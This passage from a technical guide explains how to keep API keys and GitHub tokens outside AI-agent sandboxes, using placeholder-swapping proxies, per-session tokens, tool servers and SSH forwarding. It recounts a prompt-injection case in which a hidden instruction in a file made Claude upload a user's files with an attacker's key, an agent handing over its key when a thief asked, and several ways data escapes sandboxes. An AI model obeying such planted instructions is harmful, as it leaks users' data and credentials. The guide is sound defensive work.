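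1. Claude Code addresses its request to `api.anthropic.com`. Where the key would normally go, it sends the placeholder `proxy-managed`.
2. The request goes to Docker's proxy on the host, which checks the address against the team's network policy.
3. The proxy ends the encrypted connection by presenting its own certificate for Anthropic's address. Claude Code accepts this certificate because the sandbox's settings tell it to trust the proxy.
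4. The proxy finds that the address belongs to the `anthropic` service, looks up the stored key, and writes it over the placeholder.
5. The proxy opens a second encrypted connection, this time to Anthropic's server, and forwards the request. The reply comes back the same way.
6. The proxy logs the destination and whether the policy allowed the connection.

HTTPS normally encrypts a request from the program to the service, so a proxy in between can see where the request is going but can't change it to add a credential. If the encryption ends at the proxy instead, the proxy can add the credential, but it can also read everything the agent sends and receives, including the project's code. The proxy therefore needs at least as much protection as the credentials it holds.

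The addresses and the header come from a kit, Docker's name for a packaged agent configuration. According to Docker, the developer supplies only the secret value.

Some programs refuse to start if a key has the wrong format, and some services expect the secret in the body of a request. For these cases Docker offers custom secrets, which are still experimental. The sandbox gets a random placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real secret wherever it appears in a request to the addresses the developer listed. *API Keys Are Hidden from Agent Sandboxes*, by Agenta, describes a similar design on the Daytona platform, in which each key works with only one address.

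### Setting up the nightly job

The GitHub token can go through the same proxy. Docker's *Authenticate command-line tools* suggests having the proxy run `gh auth token` on the host, which prints the token from the developer's GitHub login. This is convenient during the day, but it would let the nightly agent do anything the login permits. The team should instead store a fine-grained token for the one repository, or have a script on the host request an installation token from its GitHub App.

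Docker keeps a script's output for 55 minutes by default, so an hour-long installation token works if the script requests a new one each time it runs. For a token that lasts only ten minutes, the team would have to shorten that interval, or the proxy would keep sending the token after it expired.

Secrets stored this way are also available by default to every new sandbox on the machine. If a colleague later tries an unfamiliar agent on the same host, that agent could use the nightly job's GitHub access unless the developer has assigned the secret to the nightly sandbox.

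For access to the model, Docker's built-in Anthropic service looks for an API key, not Claude's one-year token. A team that wants to keep using its subscription can sign in on the host instead. Only the proxy then refreshes the login, so parallel jobs should be able to share it.

### Other ways to keep the credential outside

A team that only needs to protect its model credential can use a simpler proxy. Claude Code's `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` setting controls where it sends model requests. If the team sets it to the address of a proxy on the host, Claude Code sends the requests there unencrypted, and the proxy adds the key and forwards them over HTTPS. No program has to trust a special certificate. The setting doesn't affect requests to GitHub or any other service.

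This may be all the team needs for the nightly job. If one script downloads the issues before the agent starts and another opens the pull request after it stops, the only secret left in the agent's container is the model credential, and changing the base URL removes that too.

A full intercepting proxy like Docker's works with any service that uses HTTP, but every program in the sandbox has to send its requests through the proxy and trust the proxy's certificate. Blaxel, another sandbox provider, sets three environment variables to direct traffic to its proxy. It also installs a certificate and sets two more variables so that programs trust it. A program that keeps its own list of trusted certificates can still fail. In the forum thread *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a user's documentation search failed with a certificate error, even though the network policy allowed the connection.

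Interception also needs ongoing maintenance. Docker's November 2026 release notes include a fix for some GitHub requests that failed only when the user had stored a GitHub secret. Another release added a setting for company firewalls that couldn't handle the newer encryption Docker was using. A team that builds its own proxy would have to find and fix such problems itself.

The placeholder can also be a token that is valid only at the proxy and only for one session. The proxy can then distinguish between runs, apply different limits to each, and cancel one without affecting the rest. A thief who can't reach the proxy can't use a copied token, which is a reason not to expose the proxy to the internet.

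Sandbox0 (2026), which calls this a phantom token, points out that the agent must be configured to connect to the proxy, usually through a changed base URL. A compromised agent could ignore that setting. Its requests to the service would then fail for lack of a valid credential, but it might still send the team's code somewhere. Sandbox0 instead redirects the sandbox's connections at the network level, regardless of the agent's settings. Anthropic describes another option, a container with no network connection except a socket (a local communication channel) to the proxy.

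A team can also run a tool server outside the sandbox that makes the request itself, instead of adding a credential to the agent's request. For example, the agent asks the server to open a pull request, and the server contacts GitHub with its own token. This doesn't require intercepting the agent's traffic, and it works with databases and other services that don't use HTTP. The agent can do only what the tools offer, so a tool that opens one pull request in one repository also strictly limits what the agent can do with the token.

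However, somebody has to write and maintain each tool, and the server runs outside the sandbox's protection. Anthropic originally ran local tool servers inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine, but moved them to the user's computer because they were hard to audit in the virtual machine, broke when it was updated, and sometimes needed local programs such as databases. Anthropic now treats these servers like any other software a user chooses to install, so a flaw in one could expose more than the agent's sandbox.

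SSH agent forwarding serves the same purpose for Git connections that use SSH. Processes in the sandbox can use the host's keys to download and upload code and to sign commits, but cannot copy them. Opening a pull request still requires GitHub's web API, so the nightly job would need another method for that.

Docker forwards the host's SSH agent into the sandbox whenever one is running and `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` points to it. On a developer's laptop, this may let the sandbox use a key that gives access to every repository the developer can edit. The SSH agent on the nightly machine should hold only a deploy key, which GitHub limits to one repository. If the SSH agent also holds a signing key, a malicious commit could carry the team's valid signature.

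| Method | Traffic it covers | What a process in the sandbox can copy | What it costs to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed base URL | Model requests | A placeholder | One setting and a small proxy |
| Full intercepting proxy | HTTP and HTTPS, from programs that use the proxy and accept its certificate | Placeholders | Certificate upkeep, and protection for a proxy that can read all the traffic |
| Per-session token | Whatever the proxy handles | A token that works only at the proxy | Issuing and canceling a token for each run |
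| Tool server outside the sandbox | The operations its tools offer, over any protocol | No credential | Writing and maintaining each tool, and securing the server |
| SSH agent forwarding | Git over SSH, and commit signing | No key, though it can request signatures | An SSH agent that holds only the job's keys |

### What the agent can still do

All of these methods keep the agent from copying the credential, but the agent and any other process in the sandbox can still use it. If a malicious package sends GitHub a request to publish a release, the proxy adds the token just as it would for the agent, and GitHub treats the request as authorized.

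A package that copies a one-year token can use it for months. If a proxy outside the sandbox holds the token instead, the package has access only while the run lasts, perhaps three hours. It gets another three hours the next night if it stays in the project.

A proxy would have only partly helped in METR's case. The thief got the API key by asking an agent for it, and this would have failed if the agent had held a placeholder. But the thief could also log in to the machine, so they could have kept sending requests through the proxy until METR shut them out. If the proxy had been on the same machine, they might have found the key there.

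The proxy therefore has to decide which requests to allow, as well as add credentials to them. Checking the address is a weak test because Docker adds the GitHub token to requests for six addresses, including the one for gists, the short pieces of text and code that users share. Docker's policies can also match the path and parameters in a web address, so the nightly team could allow requests about its own repository's issues and refuse requests about releases.

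Some GitHub requests are hard to sort by path. The `gh` program sends many of its commands to one GraphQL address that handles both reads and writes, so a rule based on the path can't separate them. When Git uploads code, the branch name is in the request body, so a proxy would have to interpret the body to determine whether the agent was updating its own branch or someone else's. The permissions GitHub enforces are more dependable for these requests.

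A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic can do even less. By default, the proxy in Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime reads only the hostname that the program supplies, not the encrypted contents. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts outside the allowlist.

The proxy is most useful for limits that the service doesn't offer. It could accept the nightly job's requests only between two and six in the morning, allow one new pull request a night, and stop model requests after a fixed amount. METR couldn't set a spending limit on its stolen key, but a proxy can count usage. A cap set somewhat above a normal night's usage would limit both a runaway agent and a thief.

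### The upload from Claude Cowork

An attacker can take data from a sandbox without stealing a credential. In the Claude Cowork flaw, hidden instructions in a file made Claude upload a user's documents with the attacker's own API key. Cowork runs Claude's code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and the user chooses a folder for Claude to work in. According to Anthropic, the malicious file was in that folder, and Claude sent the attacker other files from it.

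The virtual machine worked as designed, and no credential left the user's keychain. The allowlist failed because it checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it.

Anthropic added a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API and accepts only requests with the session's own token. This proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. But code that took full control of the machine might get around the proxy.

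A proxy on the host can prevent the same kind of theft by replacing whatever credential the agent sends. NVIDIA's OpenShell removes any key the agent supplies with a model request and adds the real one. If someone tried the Cowork attack there, the request would use the owner's account, where the attacker couldn't collect the files.

This works only if the proxy removes every credential the agent supplies, including GitHub tokens, because some services accept credentials in more than one part of a request. If the nightly team's proxy added its token only to requests that contained the placeholder, a malicious package could use its own GitHub token to upload private code to a stranger's repository. The team can test for this by sending a request with a second token through the proxy and checking which account GitHub reports.

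Anthropic observed that the established isolation software in its products had been dependable, but the proxy it wrote itself had failed. Two months after Docker added an approval system to its proxy, a researcher found a serious mistake in it.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

On November 30, 2026, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs disclosed a flaw that could send a developer's real keys to an attacker. According to Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, the attacker would need to control a third-party kit. After the developer approved the kit once, a later update could redirect the key.

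Since version 0.43.0, released in September, Docker had asked developers to approve a third-party kit's use of each credential, and had recorded the service and addresses they approved. But according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy checked only that an approval existed for the service. It then sent the key to whatever addresses the current version of the kit named, without reading the approved list.

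Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a test server on his own machine. After the kit changed, Docker showed no new prompt, and the proxy delivered the key to the test server. The log recorded an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key. The approval remained after he deleted the sandbox.

The key never entered the sandbox, as Docker had promised, but the proxy sent it to the wrong place. A proxy that holds many credentials is therefore a valuable target, and a mistake in its rules can expose keys that no process in the sandbox could have read.

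Thirteen built-in services, including Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub, share the affected code, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic. Nobody had reported an attack when he published. According to Docker's description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), the attack works only if the victim has already approved the service and then launches the altered kit.

Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9 on the newest version of the standard severity scale, which runs to 10, and Docker scored it 5.6. The scores differ mainly because Docker didn't count harm to the account that the stolen key opens. That harm is most of the damage for anyone deciding whether to upgrade.

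Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0, released the same day. The proxy now sends a credential only to the addresses the developer approved, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth logins. It treats an approval that lists no addresses as no approval, according to the Chinese news report *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (凤凰网, 2026).

That last change could stop an unattended job. When a third-party kit has no valid approval and nobody is there to answer the prompt, Docker starts the sandbox without the credential. If the nightly job uses such a kit, a developer should run the job once by hand after upgrading, or write the approval into the file beforehand.

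Endor Labs also advises developers to review their existing approvals and watch for kits whose contents can change under the same name (Faisal, 2026, *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys*). A job that creates a new sandbox every night could pick up a new version without anyone deciding to install it. Docker's current kit format lets a team pin an exact version (Dupuis, *Docker Sandbox Kit Spec*). A team that ran an unpinned third-party kit on an affected version should consider replacing the keys it approved, because it can't confirm from the log where they went.

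### Leaks through the sandbox wall

Data can escape a sandbox even if its filter approves every connection. In October 2026 the security company AIR published a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, another isolated environment for running code. The sandbox could send an approved server a specially made certificate that caused the server to contact another one controlled by the attacker. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape and leak* that the filter detected nothing wrong because the sandbox itself never connected to the attacker's server.

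Vercel told AIR that it needed time to work out a fix, and it had not released one by October 13. AIR had found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, though it couldn't rule this out.

In June, Docker's filter had a different gap, because it applied the allowlist to web requests but not to DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a name. OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026) explains that the sandbox's DNS server passed on lookups for any name without checking the policy. A lookup can carry data to whoever runs the server that answers it. Docker's *Isolation layers* now describes a DNS server that enforces the network policy.

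These flaws strengthen the case for placeholders. If the nightly container held its real tokens, such a leak could expose them along with the code. With placeholders, the team could still lose the code, but the thief wouldn't get a real token to change the repository afterward.

The host also needs protection because it holds the real credentials. The Hacker News' *Critical Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious Guest Code Read and Modify macOS* (2026) reported two flaws that could expose host files or sockets outside the project folder. Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0. Another flaw, in the command that copies files to and from a sandbox, could expose cloud credentials and SSH keys until Docker completed the fix in version 0.51.0, according to Faisal.

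On a Linux server without a keychain, Docker stores secrets in an ordinary file, which code that escaped the sandbox might be able to read directly. A team with more valuable credentials could run its own proxy on a separate machine. Escaped code could then use the proxy but not read the keys stored on it.

### Requests and logins the proxy misses

Most common tools, including `git` and `curl`, follow the standard variables that direct requests to the proxy, but the built-in web request function in Node.js, the JavaScript runtime, ignores them by default. Recent versions of Node.js have a setting that makes it follow them. In Docker, requests from programs that ignore the variables take a second route that enforces the network policy but adds no credential. According to Docker's *Troubleshooting*, this can also happen to programs in a container running inside the sandbox. The log shows which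 route each request took.

The login fails, but the key doesn't leak, which is the safer way to fail. However, a developer who sees a test fail every night may put the real key in the sandbox to make it work, which removes the protection. It is better to correct the program's proxy settings or redirect its traffic at the network level. Developers may also be tempted to turn off certificate checks, which would leave the program unable to recognize a fake server.

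Databases and many other services use protocols other than HTTP. Docker forwards that traffic if the policy allows it, but its proxy can't insert a password. If the nightly job's tests need a database, the simplest solution is to run a temporary database inside the sandbox with only test data, so its password doesn't need protection. For real data, a tool server outside the sandbox can hold the password and run a fixed set of queries.

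A secret can also enter the sandbox in a service's reply. Some services have debugging functions that repeat the request's headers, and others issue new tokens on request. Docker handles one common case by replacing the tokens in OAuth replies with placeholders, unless the kit's author has turned this off. For other services, a proxy could search replies for the values it holds, but, like log masking, this would miss a value the service had encoded differently.

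Custom secrets need particular care because the proxy replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request. If the agent included the placeholder in a comment, and the service that published the comment was on the secret's list of addresses, the proxy could put the real secret in the published text. Teams should use header-only injection wherever the service allows it. In version 0.51.0, Docker stopped replacing placeholders for custom secrets that had no list of addresses.

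Finally, someone may log in from inside the sandbox. Docker's proxy can't manage OAuth logins for third-party agents, even those based on a built-in agent, so a login there stores the real token in the sandbox. The nightly job can't log in by itself, but a developer might log in while testing it. If the team then reused that sandbox for the scheduled runs, the agent would have a real token every night. The team should delete the test sandbox, revoke the login, and create a new sandbox for each run.
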